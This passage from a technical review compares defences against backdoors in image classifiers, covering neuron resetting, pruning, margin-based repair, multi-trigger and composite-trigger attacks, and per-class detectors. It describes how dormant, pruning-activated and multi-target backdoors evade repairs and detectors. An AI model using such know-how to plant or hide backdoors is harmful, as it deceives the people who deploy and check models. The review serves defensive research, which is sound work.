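Unlike a pruned neuron, which stays off, a reset neuron can learn something useful again. Resetting should therefore be better than pruning when clean accuracy matters, provided the neuron doesn't relearn the backdoor.

Like TSBD and ULRL, RNP starts by unlearning clean images, but it ends by pruning. Lin and colleagues and Min and colleagues both ran it on the eight shared networks. Lin and colleagues, using 0.5% clean data, measured a mean ASR of 29.28% and an accuracy loss of 2.35 points. Min and colleagues, using 1%, measured an ASR of 0.46% and an accuracy loss of 12.16 points. The result evidently depends heavily on the settings, and neither group found a setting that gave RNP both a low ASR and a small accuracy loss, as TSBD and ULRL achieved.

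The choice of neurons may matter as much as what happens to them. When Lin and colleagues replaced fine-pruning's usual activation rule with their weight-change ranking, ASR fell for most attacks and accuracy hardly changed.

However, TSBD did much worse when Iwahana and colleagues retested it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, again with 5% clean data and 10% poisoning. Mean ASR over six attacks was 47.38%, with 83.56% for WaNet, against 0.88% in the original paper. Mean clean accuracy was 79.76%.

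The retest used plain fine-tuning without TSBD's gradient penalty, because accuracy dropped sharply with the penalty. But in Lin and colleagues' four tests, attack success never exceeded 7.60% after plain fine-tuning, so the missing penalty is unlikely to explain the whole gap. With BadNets, clean accuracy fell to 29.22%, which looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method. The retest is decent evidence that TSBD's default settings can fail on a slightly different network, though it only weakly suggests that the method itself doesn't work.

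Pruning also carries a specific risk, because an attacker can plant a backdoor that stays dormant until someone prunes the model, usually to make it smaller. Yang, Xu and colleagues tested such a network in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*. Its ASR was 0.40% before pruning and 99.99% after they pruned half of it. They designed the backdoor to activate when someone prunes between 30% and 90% of the network, so resetting a few percent of the neurons would probably not activate it.

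### Repairs that avoid resets

The newer repairs from 2025 and 2026 spend less effort on finding individual neurons. Iwahana and colleagues instead estimate the trigger's overall effect on the features just before the output layer. For each class k, they look for the smallest shift sₖ that would make the network assign every clean image to that class:

minimise ½‖sₖ‖² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)·(x̂ᵢ + sₖ) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

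Here x̂ᵢ is the feature list of image i, and wⱼ holds the output weights for class j. A backdoor makes its target class unusually easy to reach, so that class should need the smallest shift. The defence standardises the ten shift sizes and flags any class that scores below −2. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the target scored −2.35 and the next class −0.44. The defence then fine-tunes the network to give the right label both with and without the shift. Unlike plain fine-tuning, this trains the network directly against the backdoor's effect.

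On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this reduced mean ASR from 99.71% to 2.43% and accuracy from 93.73% to 92.24%. The method assumes a single target class. With ten classes, two scores can't both fall below −2, so the test can't flag two targets at once.

FT-SAM, a simpler method that only fine-tunes with sharpness-aware minimisation, did slightly better in the same CIFAR-10 tests, with an ASR of 2.02% and an accuracy of 92.86%. TSBD's update rule with α = 1 is the basic form of sharpness-aware minimisation. TSBD's good results may therefore be due in large part to its fine-tuning, and Lin and colleagues tested their penalty only after a reset. But on GTSRB, FT-SAM left the ASR of BadNets at 100%, while Iwahana and colleagues' own method reduced it to 6.78%.

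Yang and colleagues' method, logit-margin repulsion (LMR), works on the class scores, or logits. They unlearn clean images and take the class that the network then favours most as the target. Next they train on the other classes with an added penalty,

max(0, z_target − z_best + 3),

where z_best is the highest score among the remaining classes. Suppose a clean cat scores 5 for "cat" and 3 for "airplane", the target. The penalty is 1, and it reaches zero once the airplane score drops to 2. A trigger that adds 2.5 to that score would have won before, by 5.5 to 5, but now loses by 4.5 to 5. A further term keeps the true class ahead of its rivals. Finally they prune the output-layer inputs whose weights to the target class changed most, and fine-tune briefly. The pruning is there to stop the backdoor from returning.

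With 1% clean data on CIFAR-10, LMR cut the mean attack success rate over nine attacks from 96.80% to 0.53%, while accuracy fell from 95.55% to 95.03%. Both reset methods usually lose more accuracy than this, but Yang and colleagues did not compare LMR with any reset method, and they used different networks.

Comparing results across papers is risky, as the next table shows. It gives the mean ASR that each group measured after the same repairs. All the groups used CIFAR-10, an 18-layer ResNet and 10% poisoning, but the attacks and the amount of clean data varied.

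| Repair | Lin and colleagues | Min and colleagues | Iwahana and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-pruning | 54.67% | 25.41% | 19.57% | 24.64% |
| RNP (prunes) | 29.28% | 6.60% | 62.65% | 13.56% |
| FST (resets the output layer) | – | 11.44% | 39.93% | – |
| TSBD (resets weights) | 2.18% | – | 47.38% | – |

RNP ranges from 6.60% to 62.65%. FST, a close relative of ULRL that resets every output neuron, left BadNets at 0.16% in Min and colleagues' tests and at 100% in Iwahana and colleagues'. Each group's method came first or close to first in its own comparison. Resetting is therefore still competitive in its inventors' tests, but the evidence no longer suggests that the reset is essential. Training the network to resist the trigger's effect seems to work at least as well, and it depends less on picking the right neurons.

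Lin and colleagues, Min and colleagues, and Wang, Hong and colleagues all ran their main tests on convolutional image classifiers. Yang and colleagues also tested LMR on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares. On ImageNet images, the ASR was 93.09% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.91% after LMR, while accuracy fell from 94.33% to 92.58%. This result is encouraging for margin-based repair but provides little evidence about resets. Applying ULRL to a language model would be harder, because the output layer has a neuron for every token in the vocabulary and an attacker may want the model to produce a whole sentence rather than one label.

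### Choosing between the options

Retraining from scratch is the best option for a defender with a large, trusted dataset, because it is the only one that doesn't depend on finding the backdoor. A small clean set isn't enough for this. In the Trap and Replace tests, relearning only five of 14 layers from 5% of the data brought accuracy below 78%.

Resetting during training makes the most sense for someone who has the poisoned data but no clean images. NONE suits that case if the likely trigger is a small patch, though it typically lowers accuracy by one or two points, and by more on small datasets. If clean images are also available, training normally and repairing the model afterwards is probably better than losing six points with Trap and Replace.

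ULRL is the best-supported reset method for a finished model and about 500 clean images, at least on ResNet-type networks. It takes 80 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 798 for fine-pruning. Neither Iwahana and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues included it in their comparisons, so its results come from its inventors' own tests. With 2,500 clean images, Iwahana and colleagues' method seems a safer first choice than TSBD, given TSBD's results in their retest.

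Pruning is most useful when there are too few clean images to train on. Zheng and colleagues' batch-norm rule needed only ten clean images for some attacks, and the backdoor cannot return if there is no further training after pruning. Pruning is a poor choice if the model may contain several triggers.

Whichever method they choose, defenders can practise by planting their own backdoor in a similar network and tuning the repair until it removes the backdoor. They should include a poisoning rate of 1% or less, because a repair that works at 10% may fail at the lower rate.

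## Testing the defences against more than one trigger

Most of the tests so far planted one trigger at a time, but a real dataset may contain several. A company that scrapes images from the web could pick up triggers from attackers unaware of each other, and a single attacker can plant several in case a defender finds one. In *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022) give the example of an intruder who wants to get through several office doors that each open for a different manager's face.

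The term "multi-trigger" covers attacks that work quite differently. *Isolate Trigger* describes RobNet, a 2021 attack whose triggers can lead to one label or several. Other papers use the term for a single trigger made of several parts.

### Four kinds of attack

The three-number inputs from the theorem's proof are enough to show the differences.

| Attack | Example | Where the triggered inputs lie | Fits the single-trigger assumption? |
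| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several triggers, one target | z = 0.6 gives "airplane", and so does x = 0.9 | Two planes | No |
| Several triggers, several targets | z = 0.6 gives "airplane", x = 0.9 gives "truck" | Two planes, in conflict where they cross | No |
| One trigger, a target for each class | z = 0.6 turns cats into deer and dogs into frogs | One plane, divided among labels | Yes, but the plane has no single label |
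| One trigger assembled from parts | Only z = 0.6 and x = 0.9 together give "airplane" | The line where the two planes cross | Yes |

The theorem allows only one flat region, so it doesn't cover attacks with several independent triggers. It also doesn't cover label-specific attacks, which use only one trigger, because it requires all triggered inputs to get the same label.

A trigger assembled from several parts fits the theory as long as no part has an effect on its own, because one mask can cover them all. It can still cause problems for a defence that scores neurons one at a time, as Veldanda and Garg's combination of a yellow triangle and a red square did for fine-pruning.

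### What a second trigger does to NONE's filter

NONE's filter divides each neuron's activations into only two groups. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the problem.

Suppose one neuron responds to two triggers. Clean images make up 95% of the data and have activations around 0. Another 2.5% carry a weak trigger, with activations around 5, and the last 2.5% carry a strong trigger, with activations around 12. The activations in each group have a standard deviation of 1. There are two natural gaps between the groups, and NONE searches for the cut with the lowest ratio of spread to distance.

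| Cut | Low group: mean, variance | High group: mean, variance | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between the weak and strong triggers | 0.13, 1.62 | 12, 1 | √2.62 / 11.87 = 0.14 |
| Between the clean images and the weak trigger | 0, 1 | 8.5, 13.25 | √14.25 / 8.5 = 0.44 |

The cut between the triggers wins easily, so the weak trigger's images end up in the same group as the clean ones.

In Wang and colleagues' published pseudocode, the threshold λ then applies only to images in the high group. (The earlier 1,000-image example applied it to every image; under the pseudocode, the two clean images at 3 would have stayed.) NONE therefore drops the strong trigger's images and keeps all of the weak trigger's. In a set of 50,000 images, that leaves 1,250 poisoned ones, or 2.6% of the remaining data. An undefended network learned the 3×3 patch perfectly from a fifth as many poisoned images.

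An implementation that applies the threshold to every image would do much better. With λ = 3, it would drop anything above 3.95, including about 85% of the weak trigger's images, and leave roughly 180 of them.

Under the printed version, removing the weak trigger takes another round. Once the strong trigger is gone, cutting between the clean and weak-trigger images gives a ratio of 0.28. Splitting off only the highest activation gives a ratio of about 0.16, however, so without a minimum group size the defender would drop one image and keep the rest. The usual form of Jenks natural breaks, which weights groups by size, would instead cut at about 5 in the first round, through the middle of the weak trigger's images.

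More triggers may therefore require more rounds of resetting, and each round reduces accuracy somewhat. NONE's reported settings suggest that it uses only one round, or very few.

This problem arises only when triggers share a neuron. If each trigger has its own neurons, each neuron's activations contain at most one triggered group, and a single round could filter out every trigger. The likely bottleneck is then the fraction of neurons that NONE resets. In a layer of 512 neurons, 3% is 15 neurons, so with ten triggers NONE could reset only one or two neurons per trigger.

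The entropy rule from Zheng and colleagues doesn't need to split the activations. The two-trigger neuron above has an entropy of about 0.84, far below the 1.42 of an ordinary neuron, so the rule would probably remove it however many triggers it responds to. But the rule removes at most a tenth of a layer, which might not be enough if many triggers each use separate neurons.

### The nearest tests of NONE

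Wang and colleagues report no experiment with several independent triggers. The closest are their tests of label-specific attacks and federated learning.

With its default settings on ResNet18, NONE cut the ASR of label-specific attacks from 92.00% to 1.04% on CIFAR-10, from 97.40% to 0.91% on GTSRB and from 59.75% to 6.55% on ImageNet-10. Having many target labels is therefore not a problem in itself, at least when the trigger pattern is always the same and one set of neurons can detect it.

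The result does depend on how many neurons take part in filtering. Wang and colleagues varied this share on CIFAR-10.

| Share of each layer used for filtering | ASR, single target | ASR, label-specific |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.07% | 0.95% |
| 10% (default) | 1.06% | 1.04% |
| 30% | 1.04% | 41.07% |
| 50% | 1.04% | 60.12% |
| 100% | 1.07% | 71.78% |

Their explanation is that only a few neurons carry the backdoor, so using a larger share adds ordinary neurons and therefore noise. This noise hides label-specific attacks, while single-target attacks are obvious enough to detect despite it. Clean accuracy stayed between 93.14% and 93.37% in all the label-specific tests, so a defender would get no warning that the filter had failed.

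Only the share of neurons used for filtering changed between the table's rows, so NONE presumably reset the same 3% of neurons each time. If so, those resets could not prevent a label-specific backdoor once the filter had let enough triggered images through. Using 1% of neurons for filtering seems safer than the default, since it did not reduce accuracy here and leaves more room for error.

In federated learning, several participants train copies of a model on their own data, and a server combines the results. Wang and colleagues simulated ten participants, four of them malicious. The attackers each planted one part of a trigger, then used the whole trigger at test time. NONE cut the attack success rate from 99.15% to 0.13% on MNIST and from 43.23% to 4.44% on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy fell from 80.31% to 78.67%.

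Those results are good, but the assembled trigger has only one target, so it doesn't challenge the single-trigger assumption. The CIFAR-10 attack was also rather weak to begin with. In this version of NONE, participants run the shared model on their own data and send in the activations, so the four attackers could send false ones. Wang and colleagues describe no safeguard against that.

### Ten triggers in one dataset

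In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of independent triggers. They planted ten at once in CIFAR-10, each in its own set of images. Six had appeared in earlier tests: BadNets, Trojan, Blend, SIG, WaNet and the input-aware trigger. The others were a single pixel, a smooth perturbation, a photo filter and "Adv", an altered version of the BadNets checkerboard.

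They assigned false labels in three ways: all ten triggers shared one target, each trigger changed every label to the next class, or each trigger had its own random target. Their definition of random labelling could also mean a new random label for every image, but then no network could reach the ASRs near 100% that they report. The table gives the mean ASR over the ten triggers and four networks, two of which are vision transformers.

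| Poisoned images per trigger | One shared target | Next class | Random targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 (1%) | 98.50% | 88.04% | 86.40% |
| 50 (0.1%) | 82.93% | 38.43% | 65.67% |
| 25 (0.05%) | 63.99% | 15.39% | 41.16% |
| 10 (0.02%) | 33.25% | 2.97% | 23.28% |

With a poisoning rate of 1% each, the triggers hardly interfered with one another. On ResNet-18, the mean ASR was 97.95% for ten triggers with a shared target, compared with 97.96% when each trigger was trained into a separate network with ten times as many poisoned images. Clean accuracy was 92.88% with all ten triggers and averaged 93.11% with one, so a defender can't tell from accuracy how many triggers a network contains.

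The next-class attack is the hardest to learn from few examples, which makes sense because ten images per trigger is about one for each original class. Ten images were enough for the input-aware trigger to reach 90.28% when the target was shared.

Similar triggers can interfere with each other if they have different targets. With random targets and 500 images each, BadNets reached 51.61% and Adv 41.76%, while the other eight triggers all exceeded 88%. The two figures add up to about 93%, so the networks probably could not distinguish the two checkerboard triggers and divided the images between their targets.

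Li and colleagues also added triggers to a ResNet-18 one after another, training for about ten epochs on each. New triggers tended to overwrite old ones. The single-pixel trigger's ASR fell from 91.85% to 40.95% after they added BadNets, and to 2.48% after Trojan. Some triggers also activated backdoors trained with a different pattern. For example, the Trojan pattern activated the input-aware backdoor 93.66% of the time.

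Such a network fails even a relaxed version of the theorem's precision requirement, under which no unrelated pattern may activate the backdoor. This might help a defender, because triggers that activate each other's backdoors probably share neurons, so one reset could damage several backdoors. None of these studies measured this effect.

### Removing ten triggers

Li and colleagues then tried to remove the ten triggers with five repair methods, using 500 clean images. Two of the methods have not yet been described in this report. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes the neurons most sensitive to small, deliberately harmful disturbances. The anti-backdoor model (ABM) uses the way triggers interact.

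The experiments did not include NONE, TSBD or ULRL, so the table contains no method that resets neurons. The ASRs below are averages of the ten individual results, because some of the printed averages are off by up to about two points.

| Repair | ASR, one shared target | ASR, next class | ASR, random targets | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.21% | 82.45% | 87.84% | 93.20–93.98% |
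| Fine-tuning | 78.70% | 68.16% | 86.28% | 91.10–91.80% |
| Fine-pruning | 65.09% | 64.26% | 80.07% | 83.00–87.60% |
| NAD | 30.79% | 53.54% | 62.88% | 85.40–87.18% |
| ANP | 9.74% | 67.54% | 79.12% | 85.30–86.60% |
| ABM | 25.66% | 48.72% | 66.23% | 89.20–89.51% |

Li and colleagues conclude that existing methods struggle with multi-trigger attacks, and the defences' results do look bad. But the table has no single-trigger row under the same conditions, so it's hard to tell how much of the failure comes from using ten triggers. In earlier tests by four groups with one trigger at a time, fine-pruning left a mean ASR of between 19.57% and 54.67%.

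ANP left an ASR of 9.74% when the ten triggers shared a target and 79.12% when the same triggers had random targets. For ANP, at least, the number of targets seems to matter more than the number of triggers. A plausible reason is that triggers with one target must all raise the same class score, so their paths through the network converge and a repair can block them together.

If that is right, repairs that work on the target label should be fairly effective against several triggers that share one target, but less effective against several targets. Logit-margin repulsion picks only one class as the target, and the test from Iwahana and colleagues can't flag two targets among ten classes. ULRL can flag any number of output neurons whose weights change much more than is typical, but with ten targets there may be no typical neurons to compare them with.

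Detection failed in the same way. Li and colleagues tested four detectors, including Neural Cleanse and one based on RNP's unlearning step. All four did well when the triggers shared a target label, but much worse in the other two settings, where none could identify the target labels. Neural Cleanse looks for labels that need an unusually small trigger, and no label stands out when every label has a backdoor.

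### Fifty triggers for five targets

In the M-to-N attack, each of N target classes has M triggers, any one of which can make the model predict that class. Hou and colleagues use ordinary images of the target class as triggers, converting them to greyscale and training a network to hide them inside other images. With ten triggers for each of five target classes, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.81% for a ResNet18.

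ANP left the attack mostly effective on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On MNIST, it cut ASR to about 20% but also made the network unusable by reducing clean accuracy to 11.35% or less.

| Dataset | Triggers per target | ASR, undefended | ASR, ANP | Clean accuracy, ANP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 99.72% | 88.93% | 93.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.81% | 90.93% | 93.09% |
| GTSRB | 1 | 99.64% | 98.91% | 94.85% |
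| GTSRB | 10 | 99.89% | 98.36% | 96.18% |

Increasing the number of triggers per target from one to ten changed ASR by two points or less, which again suggests that the number of triggers is not the main difficulty. But all these tests had five targets, so they can't show how ANP would have done with one target. The hidden pictures also change each image differently, so the flat-region theory doesn't cover this attack, however many triggers it uses.

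NAD lowered the ASR for fifty triggers to 7.66% on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell to 36.88%, and on GTSRB it was 8.31%. Hou and colleagues count this as resistance to NAD. However, NAD kept accuracy above 85% against Li and colleagues' ten triggers, so the low accuracy with fifty may be due more to the settings than to the attack.

### One trigger made of weak parts

*A4O* (Vu, Tran and colleagues, 2025) combines a slight warp, faint noise and a little sharpening in one image. Each effect is weaker than usual, so the trigger is hard to see. To stop the network from relying on a single effect, the method adds correctly labelled training images that show only one. A-Patch uses a similar method. On CIFAR-10, the full combination had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.96%, while single effects worked only about 20% to 40% of the time.

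They also remark that RNP (reconstructive neuron pruning) "completely exposed" the multi-trigger attack by Li and colleagues. If so, the threat from several triggers would be much smaller than it looks, but the evidence for this is weak. Li and colleagues used RNP's unlearning step as a detector. It was the best of the four detectors they tested, but like the others it did poorly when the targets varied.

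Vu and colleagues ran RNP on a multi-trigger attack of their own, but the attack put all three effects into every poisoned image at full strength, making them one assembled trigger rather than a set of independent ones. On CIFAR-10, RNP cut the attack's ASR to 0.72% and kept accuracy at 93.69%. On Tiny-ImageNet, ASR stayed at 100% and accuracy was only 20.61%.

RNP brought the ASR of A4O itself down to zero on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell to 36.62%. Vu and colleagues present this as a success for the attack, which is fair in that the repaired network is useless. But when they made the three effects weaker still, RNP repaired the network properly, with an ASR of 0.98% and an accuracy of 93.92%. Since RNP coped with both weaker and stronger versions, its failure on A4O looks more like instability in RNP than a special strength of the attack. Earlier comparisons of RNP also varied widely between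 groups.

The trigger-recovery method from Xu, Huang and colleagues did better on CIFAR-10, lowering A4O's ASR to 1.79% with an accuracy of 79.35%. A model can therefore still be repaired when its trigger is hidden in several weak parts.

### Detectors that check each class separately

A detector can avoid the search for an unusual label by testing every class against a fixed standard. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, do this with a measure called expected transferability (ET). For each possible target class, the defender takes clean images from the other classes and proceeds as follows:

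1. Find the smallest change that makes the network assign one image to the target class.
2. Apply the same change to the other images and note which of them also switch to that class.
3. Repeat from new random starting points until no further images switch, and record the share that did.
4. Do this for every image and average the shares to get ET.
5. Report a backdoor if ET is above ½.

The threshold comes from considering pairs of images. Let p₂ be the probability that each image's change works on the other, and p₀ the probability that neither does. In the remaining pairs, the change works in one direction only, so those pairs count half:

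ET = p₂ + ½(1 − p₂ − p₀) = ½ + ½(p₂ − p₀).

ET is therefore above ½ exactly when p₂ is larger than p₀. A trigger is one small change that works on nearly every image, so it makes p₂ large. If 80% of pairs transfer both ways and 10% transfer neither way, ET is 0.85. In a clean network, the smallest change that works on one image usually fails on another, so p₀ is large instead. If 5% of pairs transfer both ways and 75% transfer neither way, ET is 0.15.

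The formula is exact, but the claim that clean networks stay below ½ is empirical. Xiang and colleagues tested it mainly on classifiers with two classes, many of which had a backdoor for each class. Using 20 clean images per class, they found every target in 136 of 145 networks with additive triggers and in 103 of 105 with patches. On 145 clean networks, the search for additive triggers raised no false alarms, while the search for patches raised 14, a rate of nearly 10%.

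They also trained networks on the full CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 datasets with one, two or three attacks. The highest ET in any class was at least 0.65 for all nine attacked networks and at most 0.27 for the three clean ones. Adding attacks did not weaken the signal, but the highest score shows only that the detector found at least one target. Two triggers with the same target would still produce a single alarm.

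As described here, the method would probably miss a label-specific attack, because it pools all the classes other than the target. If the trigger turns only cats into deer, a change that works on one cat may work on other cats but not on the other eight classes. About one image in nine would then switch, far below the threshold. Testing each pair of classes separately should solve this, but it would take 90 searches for CIFAR-10 instead of ten.

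ET only detects backdoors, so the defender still needs a way to remove them. The defender could use ET to choose which classes to search during trigger recovery, or to check whether any target is left after a repair.

### Repeated rounds

The obvious way to handle several triggers is to run a defence repeatedly, removing one trigger each time, but it is hard to know when to stop. NONE's pseudocode already contains a loop. However, NONE resets 3% of every layer whether or not a backdoor remains, and its filter always produces two groups, so neither step shows when the last trigger is gone. An outside check such as ET would be a better way to decide when to stop.

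Removing triggers one by one also fails if a strong trigger hides a weak one. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) describes this problem in TRIM, a defence that cleans suspicious regions of each incoming image without changing the model. TRIM tests a region by checking whether the prediction changes when that region is removed. If two triggers in an image have the same target, removing the weaker one may not change the prediction, because the stronger one still produces the attacker's label.

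TRIM did well against two triggers on CIFAR-10, reducing the attack success rate from 91.56% to 3.45%. With one trigger, the rate fell from 97.17% to 3.30%. *Beyond Small Patches* treats the two-trigger result as evidence for that setup, not as a guarantee that TRIM will work against triggers that interact.

Combining different methods may help more than repeating one. Li and colleagues report that unlearning followed by fine-tuning, ANP or ABL brought ASR to 3% or less, with clean accuracy above 90%. They call these results preliminary and give no table. They also don't state the labelling scheme, an important omission because ANP's results varied so much with it. The finding is mildly encouraging for TSBD and ULRL, which also begin with unlearning.

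A defender considering NONE can test it by planting two small patches in opposite corners of the training images, each at a 2.5% poisoning rate. Running the test first with a shared target and then with different targets would separate the effect of a second trigger from that of a second target. Making one patch much fainter would show whether the filter leaves the weaker trigger for a later round. The defender should measure ASR for each patch separately, because an average of 50% could mean that the defence removed one backdoor and left the other untouched.
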